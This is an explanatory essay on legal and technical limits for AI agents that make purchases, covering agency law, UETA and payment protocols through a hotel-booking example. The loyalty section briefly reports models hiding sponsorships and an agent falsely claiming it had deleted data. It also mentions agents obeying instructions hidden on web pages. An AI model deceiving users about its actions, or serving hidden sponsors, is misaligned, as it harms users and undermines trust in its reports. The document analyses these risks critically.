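# Limits on what AI agents may commit to on a user's behalf: legal and technical designs

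## What it means for an AI agent to commit its user

An AI agent is software that takes actions for a user, such as placing an order. It is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow instructions in ordinary language. The word "agent" is a technical label here and implies no legal status. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes how an agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, fetches current information from other services and then acts, for instance by making a payment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a wallet from which the company's agents pay merchants by card.

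An agent that can buy things can commit its user to a debt or a contract on terms the user never saw. The competition authority warns that errors may be costly when an agent makes financial decisions or changes contracts. Because these errors range from easily corrected to irreversible, lawyers, banks and software companies are interested in letting agents do certain things alone while leaving the rest for a person to decide.

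As a running example, suppose a user tells an AI agent, "book a hotel in Lisbon for two nights in June, at most 400 in total, refundable". The currency does not matter. The agent searches booking sites, compares rooms and picks one. It fills in the guest's name and the dates, accepts the hotel's terms by pressing a button or sending an equivalent message to another program, and supplies a means of payment. A confirmation usually arrives within seconds.

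A card payment involves five parties. The user instructs the agent and holds the card. The agent provider is the company that runs the agent. The merchant is the hotel, or a booking site that sells its rooms. The issuer is the bank or company that gave the user the card. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the issuer and the merchant's bank and sets rules that both must follow.

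### Contract, authorization, settlement

A booking consists of three events, though it looks like one to the user. Most of the difficulty with agents comes from the gaps between these events.

When an AI agent books a hotel room for its user, the user and the hotel enter a contract. The hotel promises a room on certain dates, the user promises to pay a price, and the cancellation terms become part of the contract. Each side then has obligations to the other, even if no money has changed hands.

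Authorization of a payment has two meanings. In law, it means that the account holder consented to the payment, while in the card industry it means that the issuer approved a request for a particular charge. A person who types in a card number gives consent and triggers the issuer's approval almost at the same moment. When an agent makes the payment, the issuer may approve a charge that the user never agreed to.

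The payment then settles, which means the money passes from the issuer to the merchant's bank. This commonly takes a day or more with cards, but some other payment systems settle at once.

Engineers have begun to build the first of these gaps into their designs. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open specification for purchases by agents. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a shopping agent to present two separate signed records. The agent gives one to the merchant to show that it may buy these particular items, and the other to the firms that handle the payment to show that it may pay for them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion specification for online shopping, describes the purchase record as protection for the business and the payment record as protection for the funds. AP2 works with any payment method, so it leaves open whether settled money can be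 recovered.

Each of the three events may or may not be reversible.

| Event | Someone can still undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The hotel allows free cancellation until the day before arrival | The rate is non-refundable, and the guest owes the price even after staying at home |
| Payment authorization | The user scheduled a bank transfer for next week and cancels it today | The user sent an instant transfer, which left no time to cancel |
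| Settlement | The card network's dispute process can take the money back | The payment system offers no way to take the money back (final settlement) |

The answer in one row does not determine the answers in the others. If the user books a non-refundable room and is to pay at the front desk, the user already owes the price, even though no money has moved and nobody has authorized a payment. If the user pays in advance for a room with free cancellation, in a digital currency whose transfers nobody can reverse, the user can cancel but gets the money back only if the hotel sends a new payment. If the user pays for a non-refundable room by card, the network might reverse the payment while the contract stands, and the hotel could still demand its money. Hotels also often place a hold on a card at booking and release it later, and neither step changes the contract.

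"Irreversible" is therefore a poor label for purchases in general. How bad a mistake is depends on which of the three events have happened and what terms apply to each.

### Approval, standing permission and staged authority

A user can consent to a purchase in two quite different ways.

*Approval* is a person's decision on one specific act, made after seeing its final terms. For example, an agent booking a hotel room shows the user the hotel, dates, price and cancellation terms, and books only when the user confirms. Saying "fine, book something" before seeing a room is not approval in this sense, and a user who confirmed a room at 380 has not approved the same room at 395, even though both prices are under the limit.

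*Standing permission* is consent given in advance to any act within stated limits. The user states the city, the dates, the price limit of 400 and the need for a refundable rate, and may be asleep when the agent books. Because the permission lasts, the user may later want to change or withdraw it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic study of who should control agents' use of online accounts, includes revocability in its definition of a user's right to delegate.

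The Lisbon instruction can be read either way because it doesn't specify whether the user wants to see the room first. People often give human assistants instructions like this and trust them to judge what is meant, but a software designer has to choose which reading the agent will follow.

Under *staged authority*, an agent may do some acts alone but needs a person's approval for others. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) sorts the powers of financial agents into four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. In wealth management, for example, an agent might show information, recommend how to divide a client's savings, carry out a change that a person approved, or make the change alone. Staged authority gives the same agent different levels of power for different acts. A hotel-booking agent could search and compare freely, book any refundable room up to 400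 by itself, and ask for approval before doing anything else.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues for letting agents make at least some purchases alone, since an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just a faster checkout button. Wagman, who founded the company Integria AI, expects users to approve instructions instead of individual transactions, and welcomes this change. But an instruction protects the user only against the problems it covers, and a person who looks at the final screen may notice a flaw that nobody thought of when the limits were set.

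### Two bookings that go wrong

Banks and retailers worry that when an agent shops for a customer, the customer will overspend, the agent will buy the wrong item, or the customer will deny having authorized the purchase (Fortune, 2026). Two versions of the Lisbon trip illustrate the first two problems, and either could lead the customer to deny authorization.

In the *over-budget booking*, the agent pays 460 for a refundable room that meets every condition except the price limit. In the *non-refundable booking*, the agent pays 380, which is under the limit, for a room that the user cannot cancel.

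Software can catch the over-budget booking by comparing 460 with 400, which requires no language model or knowledge of hotels. Because the limit applies to the cost "in total", the comparison has to use the full price of the stay. That may be more than the charge on the card, since Lisbon charges visitors a city tax that hotels may collect separately at the desk.

The non-refundable booking passes that check because a program that tests only the ceiling of 400 will approve a charge of 380. To block the booking, the program needs a separate condition requiring refundability, and the hotel's offer must state its cancellation terms in a form the program can compare with that condition. In a sample instruction from an early version of AP2, a shopper asks in ordinary words for red shoes in the right size and doesn't mention refunds. A separate field records whether refundability is required, and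 its value is "true". A program can check a true-or-false value as easily as it can compare two prices. If the condition appears only in the user's sentence, a language model has to read the sentence and the hotel's terms and judge whether they agree, and a misreading may have caused the bad booking in the first place.

Even a yes-or-no field for whether a room is refundable omits the terms of the refund. Hotels might describe a room as refundable whether they return the full price until the evening before arrival, keep the cost of the first night, or give a voucher. A precise condition would state the amount, form and deadline of the refund, which is more than most travelers would think to spell out.

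The parties also know different things. A card issuer usually sees the amount, currency and merchant, so it could enforce a limit of 400 if the user had set one with it, but it does not usually see the cancellation terms. The hotel knows those terms but does not know what the user asked for unless the agent passes the condition on. The agent provider, whose software made the mistake, may have both the user's request and the cancellation terms.

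Wagman gives a larger example of the same problem and calls the result "authorized, delivered, and wrong". A family gives its agent a $5,000 vacation budget. The agent stays within it but books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach.

The non-refundable booking is harder to detect and repair than the over-budget one. A user who spots the over-budget booking in time can cancel the room and lose nothing. The non-refundable booking also causes no loss if the trip goes ahead, but if the trip falls through, the user loses 380 and may well find out that the booking is non-refundable only when trying to cancel it.

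### What a designer has to decide

Any arrangement for agent purchases has to settle which acts need approval, who checks the limits, what happens when an agent breaks one, and who bears the loss.

On the need for approval, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, offers a rule in one line. The agent must turn to a person if

p < τ, or a ∈ A, or c > B

Here p is the estimated chance that the act a will succeed, and τ is the lowest chance the designer accepts. The set A contains the irreversible acts, c is the cost of the act, and B is the most the agent may spend alone. Any one of the three conditions is enough.

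With B set at 400, the cost test flags the over-budget booking but not the non-refundable one, which costs 380. The confidence test may not flag the non-refundable booking either, because an agent that has overlooked the word "refundable" can be quite sure of its choice. The remaining test, for irreversible acts, flags it only if somebody has put non-refundable bookings on the list.

The handbook avoids this problem by treating all purchases as irreversible. But then the user must approve every purchase, and the spending limit has no effect. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which sets out sample rules for agents in a supply chain, has the same problem. One rule requires human confirmation of every purchase order because it treats such orders as irreversible, and another requires human approval of orders above $10,000. Read strictly, the first rule makes the $10,000 threshold redundant. A room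 booking with free cancellation can be reversed until the deadline passes, so it would make more sense to let the cancellation terms decide whether the agent must ask. The software would then need accurate information about those terms.

When an agent's limits are checked matters as well as who checks them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company that lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the company realizes it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent looked up its authority only at the start, and it closes the deal at a price above the corrected limit. The correct limit was on record and a program could easily have checked it, but nobody did so just before the commitment.

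When a check fails, the system can refuse the purchase, stop and ask the user, or let the purchase through and rely on repair afterwards. Repair works poorly in the server example because the seller is another organization, so the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. The proposed remedies are a request for confirmation before the final deal and a cooling-off period after it. Refusal protects the user's money best, but it doesn't help someone who needed a room that night and would gladly have paid 460.

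Wagman sees several parties who could bear the loss: the user, who may have worded the instruction loosely; the agent provider, whose model may have misunderstood it; the merchant, who may have used its own agent to bargain for worse terms; the platform that ranked the offers; and the company that carried out the payment. Wagman would decide in advance who bears it, for example by asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For the over-budget booking, that would be whoever could have compared the price with the budget. The test gives no clear answer for the non-refundable booking, since the cheapest precaution might have been a clearer instruction, a better reading of it or a plainer label on the room.

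The early version of AP2 includes a non-binding guide to evidence in disputes, which separates wrong purchases that the user approved from those that the agent made alone. If the user confirmed a screen that showed a non-refundable rate, the signed record of that confirmation shows that the user accepted it. If the agent booked that rate alone, the record of the user's instruction shows that the booking did not match it, provided the instruction asked for a refundable rate.

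Courts have dealt for centuries with human agents who spent too much or agreed to the wrong terms, and agency law has settled answers for these cases. Wagman believes that no rule today determines which party bears the loss, which is probably too strong, although it is much less certain whether the answers for human agents carry over to software.

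## Actual and apparent authority in agency law

Agency law governs cases in which one person acts for another, as when a broker sells a client's house or an employee signs a contract for a company. In the United States, most of it is common law, which judges develop case by case, and it differs somewhat between states. The American Law Institute, a private association of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes the rules in its *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). The Restatement is not a statute, but Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative.

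Under § 1.01 of the Restatement, agency arises when one person, the *principal*, indicates that another person, the *agent*, should act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests first. Whoever the agent deals with, such as a hotel, is the *third party*.

### How an agent comes to bind a principal

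Suppose for now that the user gives the Lisbon instruction to a human assistant instead of a program. Whether the booking binds the user depends on the assistant's authority, which can be actual or apparent.

*Actual authority* comes from what the principal tells or shows the agent. Under § 2.01, the assistant has it if, when it books, it reasonably believes that the user wants the booking made, and that belief fits what the user has said or done. Section 2.02, reproduced in H2O's open casebook *Agency Law*, extends actual authority to acts that the instruction implies and to acts necessary or incidental to the goal. The assistant can therefore choose the hotel and give the hotel the guest's name without asking.

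The assistant must read the instruction as it knows the user means it or, failing that, as a reasonable person in its position would. If the user has not objected to small overruns on earlier trips, the assistant might reasonably take "at most 400" to mean "about 400". Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that an agent must sometimes ask what the principal meant.

The test concerns the agent's belief at the time of the act, so it matters what the agent knew then. Under § 3.10, a principal's revocation of authority takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. In the earlier example, the company cut its limit for server hardware from $20,000 to $10,000 in its own system while its agent was still negotiating. A human buyer with no notice of the lower limit would probably still have had actual authority to close the deal.

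Under § 2.03, *apparent authority* exists when a third party reasonably believes that the actor has authority and can trace this belief to something the principal said or did. Actual authority also requires a reasonable belief caused by the principal, but the agent must hold it rather than the third party, as H2O's *Apparent Authority* explains. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an employee whose title, "VP of Operations", appears on a business card and a purchase order. A seller may rely on these and hold the company to a large contract, even if the company never authorized the employee to sign it.

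An agent's own assurances are not enough to establish apparent authority. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, apparent agency can never arise solely from what the alleged agent did. In New Jersey Courts' *Justin Gayles et al vs Sky Zone*, a child broke a leg at a trampoline park after someone other than the parent signed the park's waiver. The park wanted to send the parent's lawsuit to arbitration based on that signature. The appeals court refused to hold, on the record before it, that the park was entitled to rely on the signer's apparent authority. A merchant whose terms an AI agent accepts could face the same difficulty, because it would have to point to something the user did.

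A principal can also accept an unauthorized act after the fact, which lawyers call *ratification*. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, the act then has the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. *Ratification*, by DeMott, who served as reporter for the Restatement, describes ratification as unilateral because the principal's assent is enough. But the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another model jury instruction, requires a conscious decision to approve, made with full knowledge of all relevant events. According to a guide for businesses by Sprintlaw, an Australian law firm, the principal must also accept the whole deal within a reasonable time. American law likewise doesn't let the principal accept only part of the deal.

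### The two bookings with a human assistant

In the over-budget booking, the assistant agrees to pay 460, normally without actual authority. The hotel can still hold the user to the booking if the assistant had apparent authority. A price of 460 for two nights in June would not make a hotel suspicious, so the outcome depends on what the user has shown the hotel. The hotel has a good case if the assistant has booked there before and the user has always paid, but almost none if the assistant only telephoned and claimed to be calling for the user. Handing over a credit card falls in between, and credit card law has its own rules on apparent authority.

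If the assistant instead types the user's name into a web form, as an AI agent using a browser would, the hotel thinks the user is booking in person and has no belief about anybody's authority. Section 2.05 fits this case better. Under it, a person who intentionally or carelessly leads others to believe that a transaction is on that person's account can be liable to someone who justifiably relies on that belief and is worse off as a result. A hotel that turned away other guests might qualify if the user was careless in letting the assistant book.

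The answers are the same for the non-refundable booking. The assistant has no actual authority to ignore the "refundable" condition, but hotels sell non-refundable rooms every day, and a price of 380 gives this hotel no reason to doubt that the guest wants the rate. The two bookings hardly differ in apparent authority because the hotel knows of neither condition.

The two cases differ once the user reads the confirmation. A user who sees the price of 460 and decides to keep the room has ratified the booking and can't insist on paying only 400. A user who is pleased to see a price of 380 may not have ratified the non-refundable booking, because the message may have left out the cancellation terms or hidden them behind a link. A user who does learn the terms can't wait until June to see whether the trip goes ahead, since ratification must come within a reasonable time and keeping the room for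 months may look like acceptance.

The assistant has also broken a duty to the user. Under § 8.09, an agent must stay within actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. A user who has to pay the hotel can claim the loss from the assistant. In an example from Riedl and Desai, an agent authorized to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery spends $150 and owes the extra $50. By the same reasoning, the assistant would owe the user 60 for the over-budget booking. For the non-refundable booking, it might owe 380 if the trip falls through and nothing if the trip goes ahead.

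If the booking does not bind the user, the hotel bears the loss, but it too can seek compensation from the assistant. Someone who makes a contract in another person's name implicitly promises that they have the power to do so. Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority* describes this promise, the *implied warranty of authority* of § 6.10, as arising automatically. It makes no difference that the assistant honestly misread the instruction. The loss can therefore fall on the assistant whether or not the booking binds the user, provided the assistant can pay.

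### A limit the hotel can see

So far, only the user and the assistant have known that the room must cost at most 400 and be refundable. Private limits like these determine whether the assistant has disobeyed the user, but they do not weaken the hotel's position. Alexi's *Contract Formation the Principal and the Third Party* quotes a passage stating that a principal's secret instructions do not make the third party's expectation any less reasonable. Even if the assistant books without revealing that it is acting for someone else, § 2.06(2) prevents the user from relying on private limits that reduce the assistant's authority below what the hotel would reasonably have assumed.

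Commerce would be slow without these rules, though they may seem hard on a user who gave clear instructions. Singapore Law Watch observes that if only actual authority counted, businesses would have to make inquiries before dealing with anybody's agent, which would substantially raise the cost of each deal. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2001) argues on economic grounds that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided the mistake at the lowest cost. Wagman proposes the same test for AI agents. When the limit is secret, that person is usually the user, who chose the assistant and can supervise the work, while the hotel has nothing to check.

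Now suppose the assistant sends the hotel a copy of the instruction. A hotel that knows the terms "at most 400 in total, refundable" cannot reasonably believe that the assistant may agree to 460 or to a non-refundable rate. The assistant therefore lacks apparent authority for such a booking, which does not bind the user unless the user ratifies it. The hotel also has no warranty claim against the assistant, because § 6.10 does not protect a third party that knows the agent lacks authority. The hotel bears the loss, which it could have avoided by checking its offer against the instruction.

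If a spending limit exists only in an AI agent's settings, it gives the user, at best, a complaint against the provider. If the merchant receives the limit before the sale, the user can also have a defense against the merchant. AP2 supplies merchants with such limits in signed form.

Disclosing a spending limit can raise what the user pays, though, because a hotel that knows the user will pay up to 400 has little reason to offer a room for 350. A designer might instead disclose that the booking must be refundable and keep the ceiling private, leaving the issuer or the agent provider to enforce it. Vague wording also weakens the protection, since a hotel may reasonably interpret "refundable" alone in its own favor. If the condition arrives in a data field that no employee reads, a court would have to decide whether the hotel had notice of it. It probably did, since businesses usually cannot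 avoid notice by leaving a message unread.

Under § 3.11, apparent authority can outlast actual authority. It ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. A user who withdraws an assistant's permission but leaves its name on a hotel account may still have to pay for the next booking. Switching off an AI agent should therefore also notify the merchants that have dealt with it.

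Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can show that a system authorized an agent to act, but not under what legal authority the agent acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. For example, a valid access code for a user's hotel account lets software book a room, but it doesn't prove that the user agreed to a non-refundable one.

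### Why software is not an agent in law

Replacing the human assistant with an AI agent removes one of the two persons that § 1.01 requires. The agent must consent to act and owe duties, and a program can do neither in the legal sense. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Kolt quotes the Restatement's official comment, which likewise describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

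If software is only an instrument, its acts may be the user's own acts, which could leave the user worse off than with a human assistant. A user can argue that a human assistant had no authority to pay 460, but it makes little sense to say that a pen or a telephone exceeded its authority. Statutes on electronic contracts deal with this problem without calling the software an agent, as do cases such as *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline was held responsible for its chatbot's statements.

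Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether agency law should apply to software, and Kolt collects arguments from both sides. John Fischer proposed in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent if a business uses it as one. Matthew Scherer notes that agency law already allows for agents who use discretion and depart from their instructions, which is what people fear AI agents will do. Anthony Bellia objects that the relationship between a person and a bot would not be recognizable as that of principal and agent. Shawn Bayern thinks agency law needlessly complicates the law's response to unexpected acts by software. Samir Chopra and Laurence White take a middle position, arguing that the case for applying agency law gets stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

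Principals are not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Simon Chesterman objects that applying agency law directly to software could therefore excuse users and companies just when the software behaves least predictably. Matthew Oliver fears that operators could reduce their liability by controlling their programs less.

Kolt uses agency law as a guide to the problems AI agents raise, without trying to settle whether they are agents in law. This is sensible because every user of an AI agent has to leave some things unsaid and rely on a delegate that may know more about the transaction, and agency law has a long record of cases about both. Its rule that an agent should sometimes ask for clarification is also a good one for software, whatever its legal status. Kolt also notes that the Restatement's comment describes only what programs are "at present", which leaves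 room for a different rule later.

Another way to keep agency doctrine is to treat the company behind the software as the agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, as Blycha and colleagues report, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, concludes that the provider is the only plausible legal agent and would have to take full responsibility for what its software does.

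It must be clear whom the provider of an AI agent is acting for. If a customer asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent for a flight under $300, the customer is at best the third party, however helpful the software is. A hotel's own booking assistant would likewise be working for the hotel. Cheong and colleagues see a further difficulty when one company trains the model, another hosts it and a third builds the application, and the user has no contract with most of them. None of these companies alone fits the role of an agent who takes instructions from one principal.

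### A mistake with nobody to sue

When an AI agent exceeds its limits, neither the user nor the hotel can shift the loss to it as they could to a human assistant. The user cannot recover 60 from a program under § 8.09, and the hotel cannot sue a program for breach of the warranty of authority, because a program has no assets and is not a person that a court can order to pay. The user, the hotel or the agent provider therefore has to bear the loss.

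Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has mostly studied the relationship between an agent and its principal, the person who sets its goals, while agency law also protects third parties, such as merchants, who deal with the agent. If principals could keep the good deals their agents make and disown the bad ones, third parties would stop trusting agents, and commerce through them would almost vanish. Riedl and Desai therefore propose that AI agents disclose that they are AI and whom they represent, so that a merchant can judge whether the real customer is able to pay.

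Riedl and Desai are fairly optimistic about ordinary online purchases, because sellers already require a card or another financial guarantor, and the programs that connect shops with banks reject customers who cannot pay. But these checks only test whether the customer can pay. If the user has enough credit, both the over-budget booking at 460 and the non-refundable one would pass. They also count on chargebacks to undo mistakes, but a chargeback works only if the card network's rules cover the mistake.

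The threat of liability also makes human agents careful, but Kolt thinks that the usual incentives transfer badly to AI agents. Bonuses and fines work on people because people care about money. Oliver notes the irony that programming software to care about its own resources would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. Kolt adds that human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence, which incentives do little to fix. For example, offering an AI agent a commission would not stop it from missing the word "refundable".

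Monitoring also has limits. People delegate to save time or to use skills they lack, so they often lack the time or skill to check every step. An AI agent may also act too fast and too often for a person to follow. Other AI systems could monitor it, but Kolt warns that they might fail in similar ways, and that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent them. However, software can keep a far more detailed record of its work than a human assistant would.

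Kolt's pessimism about monitoring seems right for open-ended tasks such as running an online shop, where it may be unclear even afterwards whether a decision was good. It is less convincing for the over-budget booking, which a program can block before payment. It applies more to the non-refundable booking, which is harder to detect.

Since the software can't pay, Kolt would assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Both considerations often point to the agent provider, which can test and change the software and usually has more money than the user. Cheong and colleagues doubt that courts can easily find the party at fault when several companies have shaped the software. They suggest strict liability for certain kinds of harm, or rules that make the company holding the evidence prove what happened. Under such a rule, the user in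 the sample bookings wouldn't have to show whether the model, its hidden instructions or the booking application lost the word "refundable".

### Powers of attorney and subagents

American law has long required clearer permission for some acts than for others. With a power of attorney, a person gives an agent written authority, often over all their finances and often in case of illness. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission completed in 2006 and that most states have since adopted. Under § 201, even an agent with authority to do everything the principal could do needs express permission in the document to make gifts, create or change a trust, change who inherits a bank account or an insurance payout, or pass the authority on to someone else. In the Act's standard form, the principal has to initial each of these powers separately, next to a warning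 that they could significantly reduce the principal's property.

The size of a transaction does not determine whether it is on the list. An agent with general authority over real estate can sell the principal's house, even if it is worth more than everything else the principal owns, because the principal receives the price in return. The principal receives nothing in return for a gift, and a change of beneficiary may not be discovered until after the principal has died.

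A designer of AI agents could borrow this method and sort acts by kind as well as by cost. The agent could book non-refundable rooms only if the user had ticked a separate box allowing it, and a general instruction to "handle my travel" would not be enough. That would stop the non-refundable booking, but the agent would still need a spending limit to stop the over-budget one.

The Act does not require approval of each action, however. Once the principal has initialed the line for gifts, the agent can make them without asking each time, which suits a principal who may be too ill to answer. The user of a booking agent can usually be reached by phone, so a designer can require the user to approve each non-refundable booking, either instead of or in addition to giving general permission.

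When an agent passes on authority, the principal may not know or trust the person who ends up doing the work, whom the Restatement calls a subagent. Under § 3.15, an agent can appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. According to Kolt, an agent typically has this power when the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents, or when an emergency requires action and the agent cannot reach the principal.

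AI agents routinely hand work to other AI agents. A travel-booking agent, for example, might use one agent to search for rooms and another to pay. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that these helpers cannot be subagents in law, since a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests above those of the appointing agent. But the rule on responsibility for subagents would still be useful if courts or legislatures applied it to the provider, because the company whose agent passes on a job would then answer to the user for every helper in the chain.

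A user's limits can get lost when one program delegates a task to another. If the first program passes on the instruction "book this room at 380" but omits the refund condition, the second has no basis for rejecting a non-refundable rate. Each handover should therefore include the original conditions, and no program should receive wider permission than the one that called it.

### The duty of loyalty

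In both sample bookings, the agent may have made a mistake. But suppose it finds two equally good refundable rooms, one at 370 and one at 390, and books the more expensive one because the hotel pays the agent provider a commission. The booking meets every condition in the instruction, so neither a spending limit nor a refund check would catch it. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Under § 8.01, an agent must act for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the relationship, and under § 8.02, an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party for the work.

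Riedl and Desai describe a similar case, in which a user sets a limit of $500 and an AI agent buys an item for $450 that was also available for $425. The user may never find out about the lower price. Riedl and Desai trace the risk to system prompts, which are instructions that a company adds to an AI system and that users do not normally see. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked platform and developer instructions above the user's. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

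Riedl and Desai would train AI agents to be loyal to their users, except where that would break the law. Kolt also sees a use for an overarching duty of loyalty, because no user can list every way an agent might act against the user's interests. One version Kolt discusses would presume an agent disloyal until it explained how its act had served the user. But Kolt would not make loyalty to the user the only aim, because an agent loyal only to its user may harm other people.

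Cheong and colleagues think that comparing AI agents to human agents may do harm. An AI agent talks and carries out tasks like an assistant, so people naturally assume that it acts in their interest, keeps their secrets and reports honestly on what it has done. A human agent has a legal duty to do these things and can be punished for failing. Current AI agents have no such duty and do not fear punishment, and they sometimes cannot do what loyalty requires. For example, they may mistake text on a web page for an instruction from the user. In one documented case, an AI agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory when it could still access them. If people hear that their AI agent has a "duty of loyalty", they might check its work less, although the software would be no more reliable.

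Complete loyalty to the user could also be dangerous, because an agent that ignored its provider's safety rules whenever the user told it to would help with fraud.

Placing the duty on the agent provider instead of the software reduces many of these problems. A company can pay damages, and it decides whether to accept commissions from hotels. It could owe its users loyalty in purchases and still refuse to help them break the law. Jack Balkin made a similar proposal in 2015, to treat technology companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries". Critics replied that platforms serve many users with conflicting interests and rarely carry out tasks for any one of them. This objection is weaker for an agent that books a room for one person, but a provider whose agents represent both the guest and the hotel would still have a conflict.

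A bigger obstacle is that companies can avoid such duties by contract. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that contracts can modify the duties in the Restatement, and that providers can use their terms of service to narrow their obligations and limit remedies. Legislatures have prevented this in some professions. For example, California's Talent Agencies Act requires talent agents to hold a state license and bars them from splitting fees with employers. A provider's duty of loyalty would probably need similar legislation to be effective. The duty would then cover the hidden commission, but users would need a separate right to compensation when the software misread an instruction, as it may have done in the two sample bookings.

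Asking the user to approve a purchase may not solve the problem either. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers could use approvals to present a harmful outcome as the user's own decision. For human agents, agency law addresses this in § 8.06. A principal's consent excuses disloyal conduct only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed the material facts. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course. By that standard, pressing "confirm" on the room at 390 would not have excused the commission unless the screen had disclosed it.

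## Contracts made by software: statutes, court cases and model rules

A program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Companies' computers were ordering supplies from one another long before AI agents existed, and lawmakers had to decide whether an order nobody had looked at could form a contract. Around 2000, American legislatures decided that it could, treating the program as its user's tool. The same statutes now apply to a consumer's AI agent.

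### The American statutes

The Uniform Law Commission, which also wrote the model statute on powers of attorney, completed the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an overview by the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

Section 2 defines an *electronic agent* as a computer program, or other automated means, that starts an action or responds to electronic records without a person's review. An AI agent that books a room while its user is asleep fits this definition. Despite the name, the drafters call such a program a tool in their official comment and say that whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. They also anticipated that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

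Section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 2000) lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* has the same rule and a second one for contracts between an electronic agent and a person. The first rule covers an AI agent that books through a hotel's website, and the second covers one that emails a reservations clerk. A third rule leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so UETA does not settle whether a cancellation clause hidden behind a link is part of the contract.

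The hotel must still connect the booking to this user. Under § 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the hotel may prove this in any way, such as by showing that its login system works reliably. Under the official comment, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own, so nobody can attribute an order to a machine. The effect of the record then depends on the context and any agreement between the parties.

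A user might argue that a booking at 460 was not "the act of the person" because the instruction set a limit of 400. That argument is weak if the law treats the software as a tool. The user has a better argument if a criminal took over the agent by hiding instructions on a web page, because the order then resembles a forgery.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies alongside UETA. Under § 101(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents took part in making it, if their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define this condition, so a court must look to other law, usually state law. If the court treats the software as a tool, both sample bookings meet the condition. If it borrows from agency law instead, it would have to consider what the user had led the hotel to believe.

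### Undoing an error under § 10

UETA also lets people out of some contracts they made by mistake, and a user would naturally turn to this rule after either booking.

The main protection, § 10(2), covers individuals who make an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose a traveler on a hotel's website types 22 nights instead of 2, and the site charges the card without showing a summary. The traveler can avoid the contract by notifying the hotel promptly on learning of the error, taking reasonable steps to return anything the hotel supplied, and not using or benefiting from it. The hotel can't exclude this right in its terms, but the right doesn't arise if the site gives customers a chance to prevent or correct the error, as the usual "review your booking" page does.

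A mistake by the user's own AI agent does not qualify under § 10(2). The error has to be the individual's, and § 14 uses "individual" for a human being as opposed to an electronic agent. Section 9, which makes the agent's acts the user's, applies to any "person", including a company. Section 10(2) protects only individuals, which suggests that the drafters had human slips in mind. Even if a court held that § 9 makes the agent's errors the user's as well, the review page on most booking sites would be another obstacle, because it gives a chance to correct the error. The AI agent went through that page and pressed the button anyway, and nothing in § 10(2) requires a human to have read it.

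Whether § 10(2) covers a user's own typing error seems to depend on whose agent received it. If someone types 4,000 instead of 400 into the hotel's assistant, that person is dealing with another's electronic agent, and § 10(2) applies if the assistant books without offering a chance to correct the figure. If the agent is the user's own, the user made the error while dealing with their own tool, which the wording does not seem to cover.

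Other parts of § 10 might cover an agent's mistake. The drafters give the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets and whose own computer system changes the order to 1,000. An AI agent that turns a request for a refundable room into a non-refundable booking makes a similar change. Section 10(1) applies when the parties agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it. That party can avoid an erroneous record if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too. A hotel that agreed to check bookings against customers' signed limits, then skipped the check, might therefore lose a sale. A court would first have to accept that the error occurred "in a transmission between parties", as § 10 requires.

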